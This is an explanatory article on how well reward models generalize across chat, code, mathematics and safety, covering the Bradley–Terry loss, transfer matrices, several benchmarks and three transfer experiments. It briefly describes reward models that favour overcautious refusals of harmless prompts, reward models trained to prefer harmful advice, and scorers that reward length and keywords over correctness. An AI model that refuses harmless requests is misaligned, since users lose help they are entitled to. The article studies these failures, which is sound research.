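# How well reward models generalize between chat, coding, mathematics and safety

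## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for its judgment to transfer?

A reward model scores responses to a prompt or chooses between them. Developers use reward models in place of human judges, who can compare only a limited number of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Errors in the scores therefore affect how the language model behaves.

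Early reward models were built for narrow tasks. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives the examples of judging how helpful and harmless an assistant's replies are, and how useful a summary is. Developers increasingly want one reward model for everything a general assistant does, including chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each of these is a domain, meaning a kind of task with its own prompts and its own standard of a good answer. Preference data may be plentiful for one domain and scarce for another, so it matters whether a reward model that has learned to judge one domain can judge the rest.

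### How a scalar reward model learns to score

The most common type is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number per response. Developers build it from a backbone, a language model already pretrained on a large body of text and, usually, given some training in following instructions. The backbone converts a prompt and response into internal vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Normally, a last layer uses these vectors to predict the next token. Developers replace that layer with a scoring head, a small linear layer that maps the final token's vector to a single number. The head is untrained at first, so any information the new model has about a text at that point comes from the backbone.

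Training then needs preference pairs: a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The label can come from a human annotator, from another language model, or from a check against a known answer. The usual training loss comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it as follows. Suppose every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where the score r can be any number, turns that fraction into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. Choosing the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable then amounts to minimizing, on average over the pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss:

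loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the preferred response in a pair scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is about 0.77, the reward model in effect gives a 77% probability to the annotator's preference, and the loss on this pair is about 0.26. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss about 1.46, and the pair would have a much larger effect on the parameters.

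Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. It ignores the size of the difference, so a pair counts as correct whether the gap is 1.2 or 0.01. Two reward models with equal accuracy may therefore separate good from bad responses by very different margins. Most of the evidence on transfer is reported as pairwise accuracy, so it doesn't capture this variation.

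The loss constrains only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a 3 for a proof and a 3 for a cover letter may not mean equal quality. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, advise reading scores as relative rankings unless someone has validated their absolute scale. A preference pair also doesn't record why one response was better. Rewarding any feature that correlates with the preferred responses will lower the loss, whether that feature is correctness or a shortcut cue such as length.

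### Other kinds of reward model, and best-of-N selection

A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it gives its verdict, using the language model's ordinary output layer instead of a scoring head. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole judgment as one string of tokens, a passage of reasoning followed by a choice between two responses. In the standard reinforcement learning recipe it describes, the judgment scores 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 otherwise, so a bad argument for the right choice still scores 1. Liu and colleagues find that generative reward models usually hold up better than scalar ones on unfamiliar data but need more computation.

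Outcome and process reward models differ in how much text each judgment covers. An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, typically an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Some implementations make a prediction at every token and then pool the predictions. A process reward model scores each step, and a rule then combines the step scores. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. If four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, their mean is 0.74 but their minimum is 0.2. For a proof with one broken step, the minimum is probably the better summary.

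The simplest way to use any of these is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

### What counts as a good answer in each domain

In chat, a good answer is useful and on topic. Judging this can be hard because fluent text can miss the question. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) produces such text by having a language model slightly rewrite a user's prompt and then collecting answers to the altered version. These answers read well but respond to something the user did not ask.

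In code, the standard is functional correctness, meaning the program does what the prompt specified, including on awkward inputs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, tested reward models on this by pairing working programs with buggy versions that may differ by a single character. In mathematics, the derivation must be valid and the result correct. Tone and layout don't matter for either standard, though they may well matter in chat.

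In the safety domain, a model should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The second requirement makes this hard. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer process contains an alarming verb but deserves a plain answer. Lambert and colleagues included 250 such prompts, which have trigger words but no harmful purpose, alongside sets of prompts that a model should refuse. A reward model that always gave refusals high scores would do well on the harmful requests but badly on the harmless ones, and would be wrong nearly everywhere in the other three domains.

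The domains also differ in how reliable their labels are. Unit tests can show whether a program works, and a known answer can determine whether many mathematical solutions are correct. For such tasks, developers can often train directly on the automatic check instead of a learned reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In chat, people disagree about which response is better. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older human preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagreed. A score of 68% could therefore be close to the maximum on such a dataset but poor on a set of buggy programs.

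### A shared sense of quality, or separate sets of cues?

Suppose a reward model learns from mathematics pairs alone and then judges code well. One explanation is that the backbone already has a representation, shared across domains and drawn largely from pretraining, of something like "this answer is right and does what the prompt asked". Reward training would then mostly connect the scoring head to that representation, and a small amount of data from any domain might be enough. Alternatively, reward training may teach separate cues for each domain, so that a model trained on mathematics learns what good mathematics solutions in its training data happen to look like. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) poses nearly the same choice, between "domain-general preference representations" and patterns specific to the source data.

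A formula from Su and colleagues makes the choice more exact. They write down how one small training step on a mixture of domains changes the loss on each of them. If the step uses only a source domain d, the change in loss on another domain e is approximately

ΔLₑ ≈ −η ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩

where η is the step size, each g is the gradient of that domain's loss (the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest), and the brackets denote the inner product. A shared sense of quality would make the two gradients point in similar directions, so the inner product is positive and training on d improves judgment on e. Unrelated cues would leave it near zero. If the cues conflict, it is negative and the loss on e rises; where accuracy on e ends up lower than it was before training, the result is called negative transfer. The approximation covers one step at a time, and the sign can change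 as training goes on.

There is some reason to take the shared-quality hypothesis seriously. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode preference information, which simple linear classifiers can extract from their internal vectors. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on 800,000 pairs from across the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as labels, and another on pairs from its mathematics board alone. On a test of general human preferences, the two scored 62.8% and 62.9%. On a benchmark spanning chat, code, mathematics and safety, the mathematics-only model scored higher, 75.0% to 72.5%. However, people who vote on a mathematics forum presumably reward clear and responsive writing as well as valid proofs, so the labels reflected more than mathematical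 correctness.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained to favour harmful answers using just 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. The financial model scored the harmful answer higher in at least 90% of test pairs in every other field of advice, from law to sport. The medical model did so in at least 86% of pairs in every other field except finance (83%) and relationships (55%). If narrow training can reverse a model's judgment in so many fields, the model must represent something those fields have in common, which could be answer quality or a writing style that the harmful answers share.

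Reward models also inherit biases from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different backbones. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. A backbone evidently supplies biases as well as understanding, and those biases would transfer across domains just as readily.

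*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), however, concludes from tests on several reasoning datasets that reward models rely more on complete-looking steps and learned patterns than on understanding the problem. This is roughly what we would expect to see within one domain if reward models used separate cues for each. Both hypotheses can also be partly true. For example, mathematics and code might share a good deal that safety does not.

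### The transfer matrix and how to read it

The evidence fits naturally in a transfer matrix, a table with training domains as rows, test domains as columns and accuracy in the cells. The diagonal cells give the accuracy of specialists, which are reward models tested on the one domain they were trained on. Every other cell gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on one domain (the source) and tested on another (the target). The matrix below uses invented numbers to show how to read one.

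| Trained on (invented figures, pairwise accuracy in %) | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (backbone alone) | 66 | 70 | 74 | 62 |
| Chat | 80 | 72 | 75 | 55 |
| Code | 67 | 86 | 84 | 62 |
| Mathematics | 66 | 80 | 92 | 60 |
| Safety | 61 | 70 | 73 | 93 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The chat-trained model scores 75% in mathematics, which is far above chance but only one point more than the backbone scores with no reward training. The mathematics-trained model scores 80% in code, compared with 70% for the backbone and 86% for the code-trained model. This is substantial transfer, because training on mathematics gained 10 of the 16 points that training on code gained. The safety-trained model scores 61% in chat, which is better than chance but five points below the backbone, so the transfer is negative.

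Interpreting any cell requires those three reference points. Chance accuracy is 50% when a test offers two candidates, but 25% in Malik and colleagues' benchmark, where most questions offer one good response and three bad ones. The backbone can be accurate even before any reward training. Su and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-parameter backbone to act as a judge, and it scored 87% on code pairs, 87% on mathematics and 72% on safety. This baseline is harder to measure for a scalar reward model, because a backbone without a trained head gives no score. Researchers can prompt it for a verdict or check which response it assigns the higher probability, but the two methods may disagree.

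Comparing a model's gain with the specialist's helps correct for hard questions and noisy labels, because the specialist's gain indicates how much improvement was possible on that test. A model trained on several domains sometimes beats the specialist, so the specialist's score is not a strict upper limit. Dividing the gain by the specialist's gain, as in the 10 of 16 points above, is convenient but misleading when the specialist barely improves on the baseline. Le and colleagues, who use a similar ratio with a weaker model as the baseline, report one value of 1,537.5%. Differences in points are safer in such cases. Small differences may also be noise. On a test of 183 prompts, the size of Malik and colleagues' mathematics set, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three points.

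Scores are safer to compare within a column than across a row, because the tests in different columns differ in difficulty. For this reason, Wang and colleagues shade their matrix, which crosses four sources of preference data, column by column. A harder problem is that changing the domain nearly always changes the dataset too, including the annotators and the models that wrote the responses. When Le and colleagues kept the domain fixed and changed only the dataset, a reward model trained on one collection of helpfulness preferences still lost much of its accuracy on another. Part of any shortfall off the diagonal may therefore come from the change of dataset rather than the change of domain, and the only way to measure that part is to test each specialist on a second dataset from its own domain.

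## What can benchmarks split by category tell us about transfer?

Researchers have scored more than a hundred public reward models on benchmarks that report a separate accuracy for each kind of task. Most of these models were trained on a mixture of domains, so their scores can't be read as rows of the transfer matrix, where each row describes a model trained on a single domain. The benchmarks also differ in how their designers produced the wrong answers, which can affect a score as much as the subject does.

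### RewardBench

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Its four main categories contain pairs of responses, one better than the other. In Chat (358 pairs), a strong model usually wrote the better response and a weak model the worse one. In most of Chat Hard (456 pairs), the worse response reads well but answers a slightly different question or otherwise fails to follow the instruction. Safety (740 pairs) mostly compares refusals with harmful answers, but also includes the 250 harmless prompts with alarming words. Reasoning has 984 code pairs in six programming languages and 447 mathematics pairs. In the mathematics pairs, a human wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a reward model could do well just by telling human writing from machine writing.

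The best open model at the time, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9% in Chat, 76.8% in Chat Hard, 92.2% in Safety and 97.3% in Reasoning. Other models' scores varied more between categories. Starling-RM-34B matched it in Chat but scored 57.2% in Chat Hard. Within Chat Hard, it scored 91.9% on pairs of ordinary responses with similar quality ratings, but 31.3%, far below chance, on pairs where the wrong response answered a similar but different prompt. Accuracy can therefore differ by 60 points within chat, depending on the type of wrong response.

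A single average safety score can also hide opposite biases. UltraRM-13B scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests, but it ranked the correct response higher for 94.8% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 93.0% and 41.6% on the same two sets. The first model seems to favour any helpful answer, and the second any refusal.

### RM-Bench and the effect of style

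Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tried to remove the difference between strong and weak writers. One model, GPT-4o, wrote both the right and the wrong response for about four-fifths of the prompts. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts:

- **Chat (129).** GPT-4o answers a factual question, then inserts one error into a copy of its answer. In one example, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition.
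- **Code (228) and mathematics (529).** GPT-4o answers each problem many times. Unit tests or a known answer then identify one correct and one incorrect attempt. Problems that it always or never solved drop out.
- **Safety (441).** For 157 harmless prompts, the wrong response is a refusal, which GPT-4o wrote under an instruction to be overcautious. For 284 harmful prompts, the right response is a refusal and the wrong one comes from an uncensored model.

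*Patterning in Practice* (2026) treats the two safety groups as separate categories, which avoids the averaging problem in RewardBench.

The researchers then varied the style. GPT-4o's original responses are long and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting without changing the content, then summarize this long plain version to make a short one. Each prompt therefore has three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one, which make nine pairings. The grid below gives the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on the chat prompts.

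| Accuracy in % | Wrong response short | Wrong response long, plain | Wrong response long, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response short | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Right response long, plain | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Right response long, Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

Normal accuracy is the mean of the three cells on the diagonal, where both responses have the same style, and here it is 72.1%. Hard accuracy is the mean of the cells above the diagonal, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and it is 18.6%. Easy accuracy is the mean of the cells below the diagonal, where the right response has the more elaborate style, and it is 93.3%. This model could often detect the factual error when the styles matched, but it almost never scored a short correct answer above a long incorrect one.

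The best model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an easy accuracy of 89.0%, a normal accuracy of 74.7% and a hard accuracy of 46.6%. The hard accuracy became the benchmark's best-known result because it is below the 50% that guessing would give. It is one model's average over four domains, but the 20 best models had a similar mean hard accuracy of 46.0%. The Skywork model's hard accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, which implies about 93% in safety. Safety is the exception, probably because a refusal is easy to recognize at any length.

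High accuracy on the hard pairings may only reflect a preference for plainer or shorter answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct apparently had this preference, since it scored 69.4% on the hard pairings but only 57.5% on the easy ones. Style doesn't explain all the errors, because none of the top 20 models exceeded 61% in code even when styles matched. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge biases that their grid doesn't cover, such as one model's preference for code without an explanation.

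Leading models have since improved a great deal. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an overall RM-Bench score of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.1% for the 2024 leader. The overall score is the mean of the easy, normal and hard accuracies, so even if the newer model scored 100% on easy and normal, its hard accuracy would be at least 3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4%. The 2024 finding therefore no longer describes the best reward models, though it may still describe many others. In the same comparison, the much larger INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 75.4% overall.

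### RewardBench 2 and its uneven profiles

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them come from real users' unpublished conversations with chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, the reward model must pick one right answer out of four. Malik and colleagues produced the answers as follows:

- **Factuality (475 prompts).** Some wrong answers contain mistakes that a model made naturally. Others come from models under instruction to make subtle errors. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
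- **Precise instruction following (160).** Each prompt carries a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and only one answer satisfies it. The same model writes all four answers, so that general quality stays roughly equal.
- **Mathematics (183).** The prompts also include some physics and chemistry. The researchers checked every item by hand.
- **Safety (450).** One answer declines the request, at least in part, and three comply with it.
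- **Focus (495).** The wrong answers respond to altered versions of the prompt.
- **Ties (102).** A question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. The reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones.

None of the six domains is code. Su and colleagues sorted the questions of several benchmarks into mathematics, code and safety, and found no code questions in this benchmark.

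The table gives five of the leading results as of 2025. Skywork, QRM and INF-ORM are trained reward models, while Gemini and Claude are general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to act as judges.

| Score in % | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
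| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The Skywork model leads on average, but Gemini beats it by 12 points in mathematics and trails it by 18 in focus. QRM-Gemma nearly matches the Skywork model in safety and focus but is 29 points worse at precise instructions.

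The average has hardly risen since. The best result in *Skill-RM* (June 2026) is 85.0%, from a 27-billion-parameter language model that judges using a packaged evaluation procedure. A 122-billion-parameter version scored 82.9%. These benchmarks remain the usual tests. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) uses RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, along with RMB, Preference Proxy Evaluations and JudgeBench, which emphasizes factual and logical correctness.

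### Do category scores rise and fall together?

If reward models applied the same standard of quality in every domain, a model that scored well in one category would tend to score well in the others. Finding that pattern would be only limited evidence of a common standard, because scores could also rise together if a better base model improves all of them, or if developers with more data have more of it in every domain.

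*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the top ten reward models, from which the researchers infer a trade-off. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios that test judgments of helpfulness, such as translation, and 12 that test judgments of harmlessness, such as requests that threaten someone's privacy. GPT-4 rated responses from 14 language models, and these ratings determined which responses were labeled better. Human annotators agreed with about three-quarters of a sample of the labels.

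That correlation is probably misleading as a general result. A model that is poor at one task can reach the top ten only by being good at the other, so looking only at the top ten tends to produce a negative correlation even if there is none among models overall. Across all 19 models in the published results, helpfulness and harmlessness scores are positively correlated, at about 0.7 on pairs and 0.8 on longer lists of candidates. There may still be a trade-off among the top models, but models that judge helpfulness well generally judge harmlessness well too.

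Preference Proxy Evaluations, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), can be used to compare how well reward models judge human preferences and correctness. One part contains 16,038 pairs of answers that users voted on in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing anonymous chatbots. The other draws on five existing tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. A language model answers each question 32 times, and each pair combines a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the mistakes are ones that models make naturally.

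Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models across benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench and 0.89 with agreement with Chatbot Arena votes. Three of the 17 models were deliberately trained on reversed labels, and they score so badly on everything that they inflate the correlations. Without them, the correlations fall to about 0.8 and 0.5. Among the other 14 models, accuracy on questions with a right answer only roughly predicted agreement with human votes.

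A reward model can also do well in mathematics but poorly in code. InternLM2-7B-Reward had the highest mathematics score of all the models on RM-Bench, 71.4%, but scored 49.7% in code. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, it scored 73% in mathematics and 44% in code. The two benchmarks use different code problems and different ways of choosing the wrong answer, so this weakness is unlikely to be specific to one test. Relying on a single benchmark is still risky, because Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the best code score in Preference Proxy Evaluations, 74%, but only 53.2% on RM-Bench.

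### Why a profile is not evidence of transfer

A reward model that scores well in every category may have had training data for every category. Malik and colleagues show that category scores depend strongly on the training data. They trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter backbone on two collections of preferences. The Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs that its developers selected from existing datasets to produce high benchmark scores, and the Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. The best Skywork-trained model scored 93.7% in focus and 62.9% in factuality, while the best Tulu-trained model scored 71.3% in focus and 74.3% in factuality. Because the focus scores differ by 22 points, the Skywork-trained model's high score alone is not good evidence of a general ability to recognize relevant answers.

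In the same experiment, the choice of data barely affected mathematics, where the two models scored 60.7% and 62.3%, but changing the backbone had a larger effect. With both collections combined, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6% in mathematics, about level with the 69.9% of one built on a Llama model ten times the size. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, so a good mathematics score may reflect knowledge already in the backbone before reward training. Leaderboards don't report what the backbone could already do.

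Comparing categories is difficult because some are harder than others. The best judge in Preference Proxy Evaluations agreed with 68.6% of the human votes, while the best score on the mathematics pairs was 86%. Annotator disagreement limits only the first figure. Scores also depend on the number of candidates. If a reward model prefers the right answer to any single wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will prefer the right answer to all of three wrong ones only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. In practice the errors overlap and the drop is usually smaller, but Zhou and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 17.5 points from pairs to lists. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and part of that fall must come from this change in format.

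The way designers produce wrong answers can also give reward models clues. Malik and colleagues tried different versions of their factuality test and found that reward models detected natural mistakes less reliably than mistakes a model had been told to make. Their safety test has a more obvious clue, because the right answer is always the one that declines. A reward model that simply preferred refusals could score close to 100%. The Skywork model's 96.7% could therefore reflect excellent judgment of harm or just a preference for refusals. RM-Bench's harmless prompts would separate the two explanations.

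Response length can help predict which answer is correct, even when nobody designed the test that way. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It scored close to 50% on four of their five correctness tests but 31% on code. Always picking the shorter program would therefore have scored about 69%, more than all but one of the 15 reward models and prompted judges in the comparison. A reward model that had learned to favor shorter responses in chat would appear to have transferred its judgment to code.

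Finally, the test prompts may have leaked into training. RewardBench and RM-Bench took many of their prompts from public datasets, which developers also use for training and evaluation. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and they suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the older test. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for their benchmark, though they can collect new human votes at any time. RewardBench 2 began with mostly unseen prompts, but it has now been public for over a year, so small recent gains on it may also reflect leakage.

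### What category scores do support

Category scores are good evidence that judging responses is not a single ability. If it were, and the categories differed only in difficulty, reward models would rank in the same order in every category, apart from noise. But Gemini and the Skywork model swap places between mathematics and focus, by margins several times larger than the sampling error. Gemini is a prompted judge and the Skywork model is a trained scorer, so the format of the judgment might contribute to the swap. Two models that Malik and colleagues trained from the same backbone don't differ in format, but they also swap places. The Tulu-trained model scored 11 points higher in factuality and the Skywork-trained one 22 points higher in focus, on tests of nearly 500 prompts each.

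The scores can also reveal failures of generalization. A low score on a fair test means that neither the backbone nor the training data, however broad, was enough for that kind of judgment. A high score is harder to interpret because it could come from transfer, relevant training data, the backbone or a clue in the test. The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a reward model, and RewardBench 2 scores correlate with how well reward models pick answers in best-of-N selection.

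To measure transfer, researchers need to keep the backbone and the test fixed while changing the domain of the training data. The comparison between the Skywork and Tulu collections comes close, but each collection covers many kinds of task, so researchers would need to train on one domain at a time to identify which examples improved focus or factuality.

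## What happens when a reward model trained on one domain judges another?

Researchers have published only a few experiments that use preference data from one domain and test on several. The three with usable numbers all involve training on mathematics or code. Two began with an ordinary language model, and the third began with a reward model that could already judge every domain.

### Training on mathematics alone

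Su and colleagues trained a generative reward model on 25,000 mathematics pairs, nearly all from problem collections with answers that a program can check. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 96.4% in mathematics and, without any code pairs in training, from 86.8% to 91.6% in code, but it fell from 71.9% to 68.9% in safety.

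The same table has two further rows, "+Code" and "+Safety", which are cumulative rather than results for a code specialist and a safety specialist. The "+Safety" scores match those reported elsewhere in the paper for a model trained on all three domains together, to the second decimal in every domain. Each fall marked in the table is also a fall from the row above. Reading the "+Safety" row as safety-only training would lead to the wrong conclusion that safety pairs add seven points in code and six in mathematics.

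Averages over four tests per domain show the same pattern as RewardBench. Training on mathematics pairs alone raised the code average from 62.9% to 68.6% and lowered the safety average from 59.9% to 56.3%. Training the same backbone on code pairs raised the code average by about 11 points, roughly twice as much.

The loss in safety is less certain than the gain in code. On RewardBench it amounts to 22 of 740 pairs, which could be chance. The four-test average draws on many more questions, but results also vary between training runs. One model from this comparison and the model that served as the mathematics specialist apparently had the same mathematics pairs and training method, but they scored 83.9% and 86.9% in mathematics, a gap nearly as large as the fall in safety. However, a model that learned by imitating the mathematics specialist instead of learning from the labels also lost 3.8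 points in safety, and it gained 6.0 in code.

Some of the improvement in code may come from learning to give verdicts in the right format, since the training also penalized formatting errors, while the baseline model was only prompted. But a model that had learned only this should have improved in safety too.

A likelier explanation is that mathematics pairs teach a judge to check each candidate's work, which also helps it judge programs. The same training could make it worse at judging safety, where the better response to a harmful request is a refusal. The better response in a mathematics pair solves the problem, and a judge that had learned to favour whichever response completes the task would prefer the harmful answer more often. RewardBench's combined safety score can't confirm this, because it also covers harmless requests.

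### Training a general-purpose reward model on code

In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report transfer in the opposite direction, from code to mathematics and chat. To get training data, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, and kept the programs it wrote after the first 100 training steps. They paired programs that passed every test, as preferred responses, with programs that failed at least one, as rejected responses, which gave 52,574 pairs. For about 30% of the data, they also added pairs in which the rejected program answered a different problem.

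Zhu and colleagues then trained a scalar reward model, CodeScaler-8B, on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. On RM-Bench, it scored 3.3 points higher in code, 4.9 in mathematics and 2.4 in chat than the model it was trained from, while its safety score was nearly unchanged (96.5% to 96.4%). They conclude that learning to judge code "sharpens the model's overall judgment" in other domains.

This conclusion is too broad because CodeScaler-8B could already judge chat and mathematics before it was trained on the new code pairs. Its starting model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 80.6% in chat and 75.0% in mathematics, and is a sibling of the Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 results above. The experiment shows that code data can refine a broad ability to judge, but not that it can produce one. There is also no control in which the same starting model receives the same amount of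 further training on, say, chat pairs, so perhaps any clean set of new pairs would have helped.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and chat and mathematics improved again. This is reassuring because RM-Bench has so few chat prompts that a gain of 2.4 points amounts to about three prompts. But at every size, training on code improved mathematics more than it improved code. For the smallest model, the gains were 3.3 points in mathematics and 0.8 in code. This would be hard to explain if the models had mainly learned to judge programs and then applied some of that skill to mathematics.

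The style results suggest another explanation. In the smallest model, hard accuracy, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, rose by 7.0 points. Normal accuracy rose by 0.9, and easy accuracy fell by 1.1. The same language model wrote both programs in each code pair, so formatting is probably a poor guide to which one is correct. Training on such pairs may have weakened a preference the starting model already had for elaborate answers, and this would raise hard accuracy in any domain. It can't be the whole explanation, because normal accuracy rose by 2.4 points in the largest model.

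The unchanged safety score is hard to interpret because a model that starts at 96.5% has little room to improve. The result mainly shows that the code pairs did not lower the score. The smallest model had more room, starting at 92.9%, but gained only 0.2 points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer between programming languages, which should be easier than transfer between domains. They generated eight solutions to each problem with a language model and used the reward model to select one. Compared with the model it was trained from, CodeScaler-8B raised the share of correct selections by 1.9 points in Java, 0.6 in Go and 0.3 in C++, and made no difference in JavaScript. Zhu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the model having learned to recognize functional correctness regardless of language, but the gains are too small to support much of a conclusion.

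To support their broader conclusion, they cite studies in which training language models on code or mathematics improved the models' other abilities, but this evidence is mixed. One of these studies, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), found that training a language model to solve mathematics problems made it better at puzzles but worse at coding. Writing good answers is also a different task from judging them, so we can infer little about reward models from either result.

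### CodeScaler's errors

Zhu and colleagues examined CodeScaler's mistakes on groups of programs written for the same problem. In 347 groups, the highest-scoring program failed its tests, and in 166, the lowest-scoring program passed. The incorrect programs that scored highest were 28% longer than the correct programs that scored highest in other groups. They also had 37% more algorithmic keywords, and their accompanying reasoning was 38% longer. Correct responses that scored lowest were half as long as incorrect responses that scored lowest.

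In one example, the task is to find the minimum number of swaps needed to move all the black balls to the right side of a row. A correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.97. A solution of 661 characters, with a comment on nearly every step, scored 7.53 even though it moved the balls to the wrong side.

Zhu and colleagues infer that the model partly relies on length and keywords as signs of quality. This is plausible, but their comparison mixes programs written for different problems. Hard problems tend to need longer programs, and the reward model is more likely to rank an incorrect program first when the problem is hard. The incorrect programs it ranks first would then be longer on average even if length didn't affect its scores. Examples like the one above, which compare two programs for the same problem, are better evidence, though there could be few of them.

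The length bias is compatible with the improvement in hard accuracy on RM-Bench. The error analysis covers only the finished model, so the starting model may have relied on length even more.

### Training a language model on code alone

AceCodeRM-7B is a better test of whether training on code can produce broad judgment, because it didn't start as a reward model. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built it from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a language model for programming that can also follow general instructions. They had another model rewrite existing programming questions and generate about 20 tests for each. They then discarded every test that a stronger model's solution failed.

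The backbone model wrote 16 programs per question. A pair of programs entered the training data if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests, the worse one passed at least some, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. This produced about 300,000 pairs, all in Python, from 46,618 questions.

Zhu and colleagues later tested this model on RM-Bench, where it scored 66.9% in code, 66.7% in chat, 65.3% in mathematics and 89.9% in safety. These scores are surprising for a code specialist, because it did almost as well in chat as in code and scored highest in safety, which its training data did not cover.

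General-purpose reward models don't necessarily do better than a code specialist. TIGER-Lab's *AceCoder*, the documentation page for AceCodeRM-7B, also lists scores for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RM-Bench's original 2024 comparison. Skywork scored 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics, 54.5% in code and 95.7% in safety. AceCodeRM-7B is only about three points worse in chat and is nearly five points better in mathematics. However, the two models have different backbones, and AceCodeRM-7B's Qwen-family backbone may account for much of its advantage in mathematics.

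A model that always preferred refusals would score at most 64% on safety in RM-Bench, because some of the prompts are harmless. AceCodeRM-7B scores higher, so it must usually be able to tell when a refusal is appropriate, or at least recognize something that goes with it. This ability most likely comes from the backbone, since the reward training contained no such examples.

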